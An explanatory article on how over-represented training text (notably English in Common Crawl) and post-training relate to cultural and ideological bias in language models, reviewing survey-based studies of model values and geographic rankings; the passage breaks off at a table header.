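# Over-represented training data, cultural bias and ideological bias in language models

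## What over-representation, cultural bias and ideological bias mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. These models learn from text that people have written, much of it from the web, where some languages and countries have a great deal of text and others very little. Researchers disagree about how much this imbalance affects the models' answers, and about whether it also explains why many models lean to one side politically.

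Two invented examples show the difference between cultural and ideological bias. Someone asks a model to describe a wedding without saying where it takes place. The model describes a roughly American wedding, with a white dress, bridesmaids, a best man's toast and a first dance. The same person then asks for two short speeches, one for higher taxes on large incomes and one against. The speech in favour includes figures and answers the main objection. The speech against is shorter, opens with a disclaimer and concedes much of the case for the tax increase.

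The wedding answer is a case of cultural bias, a tendency to treat one culture's facts, customs or values as the default, or to describe other cultures less well. The default is the country, culture or viewpoint a model uses when the question names none. The tax speeches are a case of ideological bias, a tendency to favour one side of a political dispute, or one government, party or doctrine, over its rivals. The two cases differ because organised groups compete over tax policy but not over whether weddings should have bridesmaids.

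A third term, statistical skew, is more neutral. It means that groups' shares in a model's answers differ from their shares in a stated reference, whatever the cause or content. If 80 of a model's 100 wedding descriptions are of American weddings, while Americans are about 4% of the world's people, the answers are skewed relative to world population. Skew is not always a fault. For example, a model asked to name a sumo wrestler will nearly always, and rightly, name someone who competed in Japan.

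### The stages of training

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, divides the making of a chatbot into two phases. In pretraining, the first and larger phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus far too large for anyone to write, label or check by hand. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

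Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people, followed by preference tuning. Baack explains that, for ChatGPT, workers followed OpenAI's instructions to rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI then adjusted the model to produce answers like those they had ranked highly. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, but people choose that text deliberately, so their tastes and instructions can strongly influence the model.

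### Over-representation as a ratio

A group is over-represented when its share of the training text is larger than its share of a stated reference. As a ratio:

over-representation = share of the training text ÷ share of the reference

A value of 1 means that the group's share of the text equals its share of the reference, and a value of 2 means that it is twice its share of the reference. Readers can interpret the value only if they know which reference was used.

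English is an obvious example of over-representation. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a free archive of web pages about once a month, and many developers take training text from it. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of a late-2025 release, followed by Russian at 6.48%.

The language catalogue Ethnologue counted about 1.49 billion English speakers in 2026, including people who speak it as a second language. That is about 18% of a world population of about 8.3 billion, which gives a ratio of 2.3. Counting only the 372 million native speakers raises the ratio to about 9.

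The other references in the table come from two organisations that measure languages online. *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) is by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity. It counts a person once for each language they speak, so its percentages are shares of all speaker-language pairs and are lower than shares of people would be. *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) is a commercial survey of websites by W3Techs.

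| Reference | English share of the reference | Over-representation of English in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| World population, native speakers only | 4.5% | 9.4 |
| World population, all speakers | 18% | 2.3 |
| Speakers, counted once per language (OBDILCI) | 14.13% | 3.0 |
| Internet users, counted once per language (OBDILCI) | 15.48% | 2.7 |
| Text published on the web, by page (OBDILCI) | 20.08% | 2.1 |
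| Text published on the web, by site (W3Techs) | 49.7% | 0.8 |

So the same archive has nine times too much English or slightly too little, depending on the reference. The gap between the last two rows reflects a dispute about method. If a company's website has English, Spanish and Arabic versions of equal length, a count of pages makes the site one-third English. According to OBDILCI's *English@Web*, W3Techs gives each site a single language, which tends to be English for a multilingual site. OBDILCI has since built a detector that accounts for a site's different language versions. In OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), English made up 22% of pages on the million most visited sites.

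Counting pages is the better match for a page archive like Common Crawl. But OBDILCI's 20% for the whole web is a model estimate, not a count. The model assumes that content in a language grows with the number of its speakers online, and OBDILCI puts the margin of error at ±20%. This assumption matters a lot for Chinese, which makes up 19% of the web according to the model but under 3% of what the detector found on the most visited sites. OBDILCI suspects that the list of sites leaves out those that people in China visit. That is plausible, but then the direct measurement cannot confirm the figure for the whole web.

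The dispute matters because it decides where the excess of English comes from. On OBDILCI's figures the ratio against speakers splits into two factors:

42.08 ÷ 14.13 = (20.08 ÷ 14.13) × (42.08 ÷ 20.08) ≈ 1.4 × 2.1 ≈ 3.0

The factor of 1.4 is how over-represented English is on the web relative to its speakers, and the factor of 2.1 is what Common Crawl adds by its choice of pages. If W3Techs' 49.7% is used as English's share of the web instead, the web's factor rises to 3.5 and Common Crawl's falls to 0.8, so the archive only passes on an existing imbalance. OBDILCI's estimate looks closer to the truth, given the problems with counting sites, but its model ties content to users, which keeps the web's factor near 1 almost by construction.

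The ratio also doesn't show how much text each language has. Measured against OBDILCI's count of speakers, Russian has a ratio of 2.7, nearly as high as English, yet the archive holds more than six times as much English as Russian. If a model picks up whatever pattern is most common, the amount of text should matter more than the ratio, especially since generating text can enlarge a majority further, as San Martín notes.

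### Why Common Crawl is not the whole web

Common Crawl's staff reject the claim, made by journalists and consultants, that models are products of "the entire internet". Common Crawl's April 2026 release holds 2.19 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026). OBDILCI estimates that the web has more than 40 billion, so one release covers perhaps 5% of it, though nobody knows the true total.

This 5% is not a random sample either. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how the crawler chooses pages. It scores each domain by how many other domains link to it, directly or through a chain of links, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. A well-connected site such as Wikipedia is always included, but a small language community's site may be left out if few others link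 to it. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have been in an earlier one. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler completely or almost completely. The crawler also runs on machines in the United States, so many multilingual sites send it their English version, which increases the share of English in the data.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to send in web addresses. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 people had helped to add just over 4,700. Each address can lead the crawler to further pages, but the number is tiny compared with two billion pages.

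The 42% is also a figure for the raw archive, which developers filter before training a model on it. They remove menus, duplicates and pages with banned words, and often keep only pages that resemble a sample they consider good. Baack found that the most popular filtered versions are in English only, so if a model learned from one of these, English makes up close to 100% of the archive text in its training data. Other developers filter for many languages. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish the composition of their training text, so outsiders cannot work out the ratio for those models, and the archive's figure is the best public substitute, though a rough one.

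### Language, country and culture

Software can detect the language of a page, so English is easy to count, but a page's country of origin is much harder to determine. Common Crawl sorts its pages by the ending of their web address. In 2026, European endings such as .de and .fr account for 29.70% of pages, Asian endings for 8.89%, North American endings for 1.59% and African endings for 0.61%. The North American figure is useless as a measure of American text because most American sites use .com. The method cannot assign .com and .net pages to a region, and together they make up 44.95% of all pages. They cannot all be counted as American either, because W3Techs (2026) found that about a third of .com sites are in a language other than English.

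Another approach is to look at server location. San Martín cites an estimate that servers in the United States host 51.3% of the content in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Google released. India is second with 3.4%. The United States has roughly 300 million English speakers and India 270 million, so the share of English in a corpus is a poor guide to which country the English comes from. The server figures probably overstate the American share, because a newspaper in Mumbai can rent space on a machine in Virginia.

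Culture is harder to identify than language, and no software can read it directly from a text. An American travel writer may describe a wedding in Rajasthan, and an Indian novelist may set a book in New Jersey. Countries that share a language also differ in their words and customs, and this can show up in a model's answers. San Martín reports a test in which three models were asked to suggest Austrian terms and gave some that are used in Germany instead, although German itself was well supported. A model trained on a perfect balance of languages could therefore still default strongly to one culture. Language counts remain the most common evidence about training text mainly because they are the easiest to get.

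### What caused a bias, and what the bias is about

People often confuse where a bias came from with what it favours. A bias can come from the shares of different groups in the corpus, from the examples and ratings used in post-training, or from a decision by the developer. It may favour a default culture or one side in a dispute. Any of these sources can produce either kind of bias, as these hypothetical cases show.

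| Cause | A default culture | A side in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the corpus | The web has far more descriptions of American weddings than of Nigerian ones | Most of the text about a government in its own language comes from that government |
| Examples and ratings in post-training | Raters from one country prefer answers that fit its manners | Raters prefer the essay whose conclusion they share |
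| A developer's decision | A company has its assistant assume American law and units | A company tells its assistant not to criticise a ruling party |

The definitions of cultural and ideological bias don't specify where a bias comes from or whether anyone intended it, although people usually attribute cultural bias to unintended effects of the training data and ideological bias to deliberate choices by the developer. San Martín traces cultural bias to the over-representation of Anglo-American and other rich-world cultures in the training data, but also warns that preference tuning often rests on North American norms and can push a model further toward an American outlook. That would be a cultural bias caused by post-training. Ideological bias could also come from the training data. A model might favour one side of the tax dispute only because that side's supporters write more online, even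 if nobody at the company wanted it to.

Keeping the questions separate matters in practice because the cause determines which remedy could work. Adding Nigerian text to the corpus, for example, will do little to change a default that comes from the raters. A model can also lean toward one party without anyone having intended it.

Some answers can be classified as both cultural and ideological bias. For example, a wedding with two grooms is ordinary in some countries and politically contested in others. Researchers disagree about whether tests can separate the two kinds of bias in such cases.

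Researchers disagree about the causes. Some think cultural bias arises mainly because models reproduce the proportions of their pretraining text, so the people who write most of the web set the default. Others put more weight on post-training, where a fairly small group of people decides what a good answer looks like. Proposed explanations for the left–right lean of many models include the politics of the available text, the preferences of raters, and side effects of training a model to be truthful or harmless. Governments may also shift a model's answers by filling the web with text they have scripted or selected. Some argue that the distinction between cultural and ideological bias is weaker than it looks, since a culture's defaults already include positions on family, religion and authority that its critics would call political.

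## Whose values and opinions model answers resemble

Most research on cultural bias starts from the model's answers, because researchers can't measure the culture of a training corpus directly. They ask a model questions about God, abortion, trust and authority that pollsters have asked people in more than a hundred countries, then look for the country whose people answer most like the model. They usually find that models answer like people in rich Western countries. Critics object that a model's answers change so much with the wording of the questions that the match may mean little.

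### Putting a survey to a model

The World Values Survey has collected data on people's values and beliefs since 1981, in countries that together have over 90% of the world's population. Many studies of language models use its questions. Others use polls by the American Pew Research Center, or the Values Survey Module of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Hofstede's 24 questions yield six scores for each country, one of which runs from collectivism to individualism. His survey grew out of a study of one international company's employees, so many of its questions are about bosses and jobs.

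A model needs more instruction than a person does to answer survey questions about values. When asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes replied "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI does not need leisure. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a preprint by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, reports similar switching in other models. Most earlier studies did nothing to prevent it, so some of their averages probably mix answers for a human with answers for a machine. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting with an instruction such as "You are an average human being" and asking for only a number. They may also ask each question several times, because a model picks its words partly by chance.

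The simplest method compares a model's average answer with a country's. Another uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 70% and "disagree" 30%, researchers can treat it as a population in which 70% of people agree, and compare that with a country where 55% do. This captures disagreement within a country, which an average hides. But the most probable first word does not always match the answer the model writes. For some models the two differ more than half the time, according to research cited in *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

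### The cultural map

The best-known comparison uses the cultural map of political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries on two axes based on answers to ten survey questions.

| Topic | What the respondent rates or chooses |
|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy they are, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
| Trust | Whether most people deserve trust or one has to be careful |
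| Authority | Whether more respect for authority would be good, bad or neither |
| Petitions | Whether they have signed one, might sign one or never would |
| God | How important God is in their life, from 1 to 10 |
| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
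| National goals | The two most important of order, a say in government, lower inflation and free speech |
| Children | Up to five qualities, from a list of eleven, that children should learn at home |

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this map from 393,536 interviews and then added OpenAI's models to it. They updated the study before *PNAS Nexus* published it in 2024.

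They first turned each interview into ten numbers on a common scale. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most between people, and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, they rotated the two sums so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.

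The horizontal axis of the map runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, with their emphasis on religion, family and authority, to secular ones. A fixed formula stretches and shifts the two sums to fit the published map:

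x = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01

A country's position is the average position of its respondents. The analysis covers 107 countries and excludes five others where at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers.

A model gets its position from the same weights. Tao and colleagues standardised its ten answers using the human averages and spreads, applied the weights and the formula, and repeated this for ten versions of the opening instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The average of the ten positions is the model's point on the map. Its distance from a country is the ordinary straight-line distance:

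d = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can appear next to Finland even if its answers differ from Finns' on many subjects, including some of the ten questions.

### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. As a group, these were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and farthest from the countries that the map classes as African-Islamic. They reported nearest and farthest countries for four of the models:

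| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) | Average distance from all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 |

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They agreed much less on the axis from traditional to secular values, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were fairly secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. There was no trend over time. Telling a model to answer as a person from a named country moved its answers closer to that country's in most cases.

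Arguments about training data often start from this study. Tao and colleagues offered three possible causes of the Western lean: the English wording of the questions, a skewed corpus, and the values of OpenAI's American developers. They also speculated that human feedback in post-training had made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. Their design could not separate these causes, because they saw only the finished models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, overstate the study's claim when they write that Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to the composition of the training data. Tao and colleagues also cautioned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

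### Earlier comparisons with opinion polls

The cultural map shows each country as a single point, which hides differences within countries that earlier work had already found in the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared nine models' answers to 1,489 Pew survey questions with those of the American public and of groups within it. According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, none of the models matched the public as a whole, and the recent preference-tuned models matched it worst. The models were least representative of people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped only a little.

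A model that resembles "the United States" may resemble some Americans much more than others. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the group that models resemble most as left-leaning, educated and wealthy. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, note that two of Santurkar's generally liberal models gave markedly conservative answers about religion. Opinions on health in other countries seem to follow a similar pattern. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models reproduce the attitudes of internet users, and of people with more education and income, more faithfully than those of others.

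Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They combined questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Naming a country in the question could bring the answers closer to that country's, but the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Asking in Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not reliably bring them closer to the views of speakers of those languages.

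### Other languages and newer models

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested whether a model's answers reflect a different culture when its user switches languages. They studied ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. They prepared 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. In some versions they asked how a human in general would answer, and in others how someone of a particular nationality, such as an Egyptian or a Brazilian, would answer. They collected 332,640 answers in total.

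The prompt's language and the country named in it both changed the models' answers, but naming a country brought the answers closer to its people's views than using its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed biased towards the values of the same four of the study's 11 countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The home country of the company that developed a model made little difference. All ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

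Japan's place on this list is surprising because neither its language nor its culture is Western. One possible reason is that models often give neutral answers, which resemble those of any country whose averages are near the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent resemblance to particular countries is a result of cautious answers.

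A method that never asks for the model's own opinion gives more mixed results. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write out the replies. A second model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour on each topic with the real share in the World Values Survey. The prompts never named a country, so only their language hinted at one.

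One study tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, and in Danish, three were closer to American values than to Danish ones. In Portuguese, none were closer to American values than to those of Portugal and Brazil. In English, all six were closer to American values than to those of English-speaking countries in general.

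Models that were better at a language did not reliably match its speakers' values more closely either. Among the Gemma models, cultural match improved with language skill in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as skill improved. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural match better than its language skill did.

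Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey 50 times to each of eight more recent models and compared each model's six scores with those of six countries. Five models came closest to the United States, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-5's scores differed from the American ones by about 15 points on average. The DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any of the other five countries.

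These rankings have two problems. The comparison included only China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, so "closest to the United States" could just mean closest to rich Western countries, since France was the only other one included. The scores also depend on a constant in each of Hofstede's formulas, and Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of each scale at 50. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the constants behind the published country scores are unreported, so absolute scores are not comparable. A wrong constant would shift every model's score by the same amount and could change which country came out nearest. This may help to explain why Luther and Brown found GPT-4 closest to Iran, while Tao and colleagues had put it closest to Australia and far from the Muslim countries on their map.

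Researchers also disagree about whether Chinese models differ from American ones. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models prioritize values like autonomy, while Chinese models prioritize values like harmony. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, also found different outlooks in ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of eight models in which the American ones were less collectivist. These findings don't necessarily contradict the studies in which all models look alike, because a Chinese model could put more weight on harmony than an American one does while both remain closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones.

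### How much of an answer is noise

All of these studies assume that a model's answers say something stable about the model. Nguyen and Ahmad put this to the test with 12 models on a cultural map of 88 countries. Nine of the 12 were small models that can run on a personal computer. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model and each of the ten questions they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

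noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures spread. σ_seed is the spread of one model's answers to the same prompt given ten times. σ_prompt is the spread of its answers over 30 wordings of the opening instruction. σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of the different models. For GPT-4o on respect for authority, the three figures were 0.52, 0.50 and 0.59, so the ratio was (0.52 + 0.50) / 0.59, or about 1.7. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, when the ratio is above 1, one round of questions cannot reliably tell a model apart from the average of the others.

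The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers. Answers were least reliable on abortion and national goals. GPT-4o was above 1 on six questions out of ten and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two, so larger models aren't necessarily more consistent.

The tone of the instruction also affected the answers. The 30 wordings came in neutral, friendly and "combative" versions. The combative version was fairly mild and asked for a direct and decisive answer. Yet changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1.

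Tao and colleagues checked ten wordings and saw no clear pattern, but all ten were close synonyms, so other changes of wording could still have larger effects.

These problems seriously weaken any claim that a certain model is Finnish rather than Dutch in outlook, but they matter much less for the claim that models lean Western. The ratio's denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call σ_culture, measures only the spread between models, not between countries. The more strongly the models share a bias, the smaller σ_culture becomes and the worse the ratio. Suppose that 12 models all rate homosexuality at 9 or 10, with a spread of 0.4 between them, and that one model's answers have a total noise of 0.5. Its ratio is 1.25, so it fails the test. But in a country where the average answer is 3, all 12 models would still clearly differ from the public.

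A model can have a low ratio even when its answers are unstable. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of 29 other wordings, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from each other on that question. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise is a strict choice. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to about 0.86.

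Khan and colleagues measured the instability of models' answers against real differences between countries, which makes their evidence harder to dispute than the noise-to-signal ratio. They gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. The models' answers often changed by more than that, though the meaning of the questions stayed the same.

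Their test of indirect preferences was less one-sided. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which they would favour. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters changed the ratings for several cultural dimensions, most of all long-term against short-term thinking, but hardly changed them for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

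Khan and colleagues also showed that one question format can create a bias that another does not. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries and got a similar ranking when the model had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced choices may still matter if someone builds a system that has to choose, but they are weak evidence that the model values people of some nationalities more than others.

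All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, including four from Chinese developers. Random noise should have scattered them across both halves. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so a change of tone does not explain the lean.

The agreement among all ten models is weaker evidence than it seems because the models are not independent, and three are versions of Qwen. The middle of an answer scale also doesn't correspond to the middle of the map. If people in most countries rate homosexuality well below 5, a model that answers 5 because it is hedging, or answers at random, will look more tolerant than the world average. Running random answers through the same calculation would show how much this matters. It can't fully explain the result, though, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini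 and Mistral-7B gave homosexuality a 10 in every valid answer, whatever the wording.

The models were split on the vertical axis, however, with six of the ten on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Their positions ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. Tao and colleagues had also found disagreement on this axis. The finding that has held up is therefore a shared lean towards self-expression, which is a weaker result than a position near Protestant Europe.

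The exact coordinates are not very reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their axes from country averages, whereas Tao and colleagues used individual respondents, so a unit may not mean the same on both maps. A country's average answer on trust also combines yes and no answers, while a model usually has to pick one, which looks extreme against the narrow spread of country averages. This may be why GPT-4o-mini ended up at 6.05 on the horizontal axis and GPT-4o at 3.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position at 1.28 is therefore not good evidence that it is much less Western than GPT-4o.

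Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the Western lean has more to do with their survey, ten questions in English, than with training data. A broader study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté makes this less likely, because it used other questions and 11 languages and still found that the models favoured a few rich countries. When they repeated an identical prompt, on average 87% of the answers matched the most common one, so most of the instability in the answers seems to come from changes to the prompt rather than chance.

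### From a few questions to a whole culture

A model's answers to ten questions would not show that it shares a country's culture in general, even if those answers were perfectly stable. Khan and colleagues tested whether a match on some issues predicts a match on others. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's scores, then regrouped them using only some of the scores and checked how well the groupings agreed. With one or two scores, the agreement was little better than chance, and it became close only when they included most of the six. This was as true of the human data as of the models' answers, so the weakness is in the method of summing up a culture with a few scores.

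A model's answers can also be far from those of every country, including the one they most resemble. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and measured how far the answers were from those of real people. The average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the average distance between the peoples of different countries. So on average, people from another country would be a better guide to how Indonesians answer than a model told to answer as an Indonesian. When software optimised the instruction using real examples, the ratio fell to 1.9. The size of this drop suggests that part of the gap came from how the models used the answer scale, but a considerable gap remained.

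Rystrøm and colleagues got a similar result with their indirect method. Most pairs of countries in their study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 across topics, while the best match between a model and a country was only about 0.4. GPT-4o's distance from Finland is only 0.20, but it is measured on a map that discards most of the differences between people.

Khan and colleagues think that such tests may still give stable results under specific conditions. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own findings. This seems right. A broad lean is worth believing if it appears with different questions, languages and models, but a ranking of countries from one questionnaire usually isn't.

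### Refusals and the case of AceGPT

Some models could not be given a position because they refused to answer. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's wordings. Refusals are more common on some topics than others. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the question with the fewest valid answers was about national pride, followed by one about abortion. Countries differ a great deal on such questions, so refusals remove some of the best evidence about a model's values. Several of these questions are also matters of party politics, which makes it harder to separate cultural bias from ideological bias.

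Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused to answer the original question about God's importance. The reworded version was the least reliable of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the question's typical noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

The model that had not answered every question was AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. It should have been a good test case, because if training text determines a model's values, a model trained on a lot of Arabic text should move towards Arab countries on the map. But AceGPT gave no valid answer about national pride under any of the 30 wordings, and it answered the question about God under only four. In a separate test with one fixed wording, it answered the question about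 national pride in five runs out of ten, so it did not refuse consistently. Nguyen and Ahmad left AceGPT off the map because they require an answer to every question.

For illustration only, they filled the gap with a neutral value. This put AceGPT at about 0.5 on the horizontal axis and 1.5 on the vertical, near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any Arab country. They take this as a sign that the composition of the training data does not explain the Western lean.

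The evidence is too weak to show whether the Arabic training text moved the model's values towards Arab ones. The model's position depends on an answer that it never gave and on others that it gave only occasionally. At 0.5, that position is also less self-expressive than that of any of the ten models that the researchers could place, which could equally hint at some movement towards Arab values. All the questions were in English, although the developers had adapted the model for Arabic. Most importantly, one position cannot show a change, so researchers would have to question the same model before and after its Arabic training, in both languages, with questions that it will answer.

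## Which countries, places and markets model answers favour

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to recommend a film, a laptop or a city to visit than to rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers have therefore also studied which places models rank highly, which country's laws they quote when the user names no country, and what they recommend. In most of these tests, models favour rich Western countries, above all the United States. Whether this is unfair depends on what share of the answers those countries ought to have, and researchers often don't say what that share is.

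### Ranking places against each other

The largest such test is an audit of ChatGPT by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), reported in *The silicon gaze*. Between March and May 2025 they put 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" to GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 311 kinds of comparison, including safety, bread, beauty and body odour. The places were 197 countries and territories, the states of Brazil and the United States, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. They instructed the model to always pick one place and to reply with only its name.

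They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, because on some questions the model always chose whichever place came first. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither place's score changed. Comparing all 197 countries once took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions, and a country's score could range from −196 to 196.

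Every high-income country ranked in the top group for where people are smarter, while most African countries ranked in the lowest, with Chad last. Similar patterns appeared within countries. São Paulo ranked above the poorer states of Amazonas and Maranhão for intelligence, and the neighbourhoods that ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be whiter or richer. According to Kerche and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, an early study of GPT-3.5 and other models, also found that richer areas got better ratings for how likeable, attractive and intelligent their residents were.

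Wealthier places did not always rank highest. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Nigeria did well for music. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports that the city ranked high for food, low for the attractiveness of its residents and their trust in government, and first for drug use.

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five overlapping biases:

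| Bias | What it means | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with little accessible text rank low | Most of Africa on how "artsy" people are |
| Pattern | Words that often occur together drive the answer | Rich countries and "smart" |
| Averaging | One widely repeated theme stands for a whole place | Iran and Persian poetry |
| Trope | Stereotypes fill gaps in the evidence | North Korea as the stingiest country |
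| Proxy | Something countable replaces a vaguer quality | Start-up funding for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

The University of Oxford's announcement of the work, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), presents the five biases as helping to explain why well-documented regions do well, but the paper itself calls its discussion interpretive. The scheme is also hard to refute because almost any rank fits one of the five biases. For example, scarce text can push a country down through availability bias or up through averaging bias.

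The forced choice is a more serious problem, because the scores show how consistently the model chose a place, not how strongly it favoured it. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0.1. This exaggerates small preferences. Suppose that at the usual temperature of 1 a model would choose Germany over Brazil 55% of the time. At 0.1, the odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the tenth power, so the model chooses Germany 88% of the time. A country could therefore rank near the top because of many slight preferences. In Khan and colleagues' test on the value of human lives, the ranking disappeared once the model could decline to choose, which suggests that some of these rankings would too. However, about 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on insulting personal traits such as stupidity and ugliness.

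Countries cannot be fairly ranked by how their people smell, so any consistent ranking is a stereotype. Some countries really are more dangerous than others, so a model's ranking by safety could reflect knowledge, prejudice or both. Comparing that ranking with crime statistics would help to separate the two, but Kerche and colleagues leave such comparisons to later work.

### Questions that leave out the country

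Factual questions can test for geographic bias without forcing a choice. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose right answer depends on a country that the question does not name, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the right answers for 49 "locales", such as Spanish in Mexico. The resulting test, LocQA, has 2,156 question-answer pairs (44 × 49). The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

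They measured how far models lean towards American answers when the question is in another language:

US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share of the language's locales where that answer is correct

The second term allows for coincidence. A model that gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesian may be thinking of the United States, but 21 is also correct for Indonesia. On average the American answer was correct for 26% of locales and appeared in 50% of responses, so the bias was 0.24. It ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A second model sorted the responses into types:

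| Type | Average share of responses | Example |
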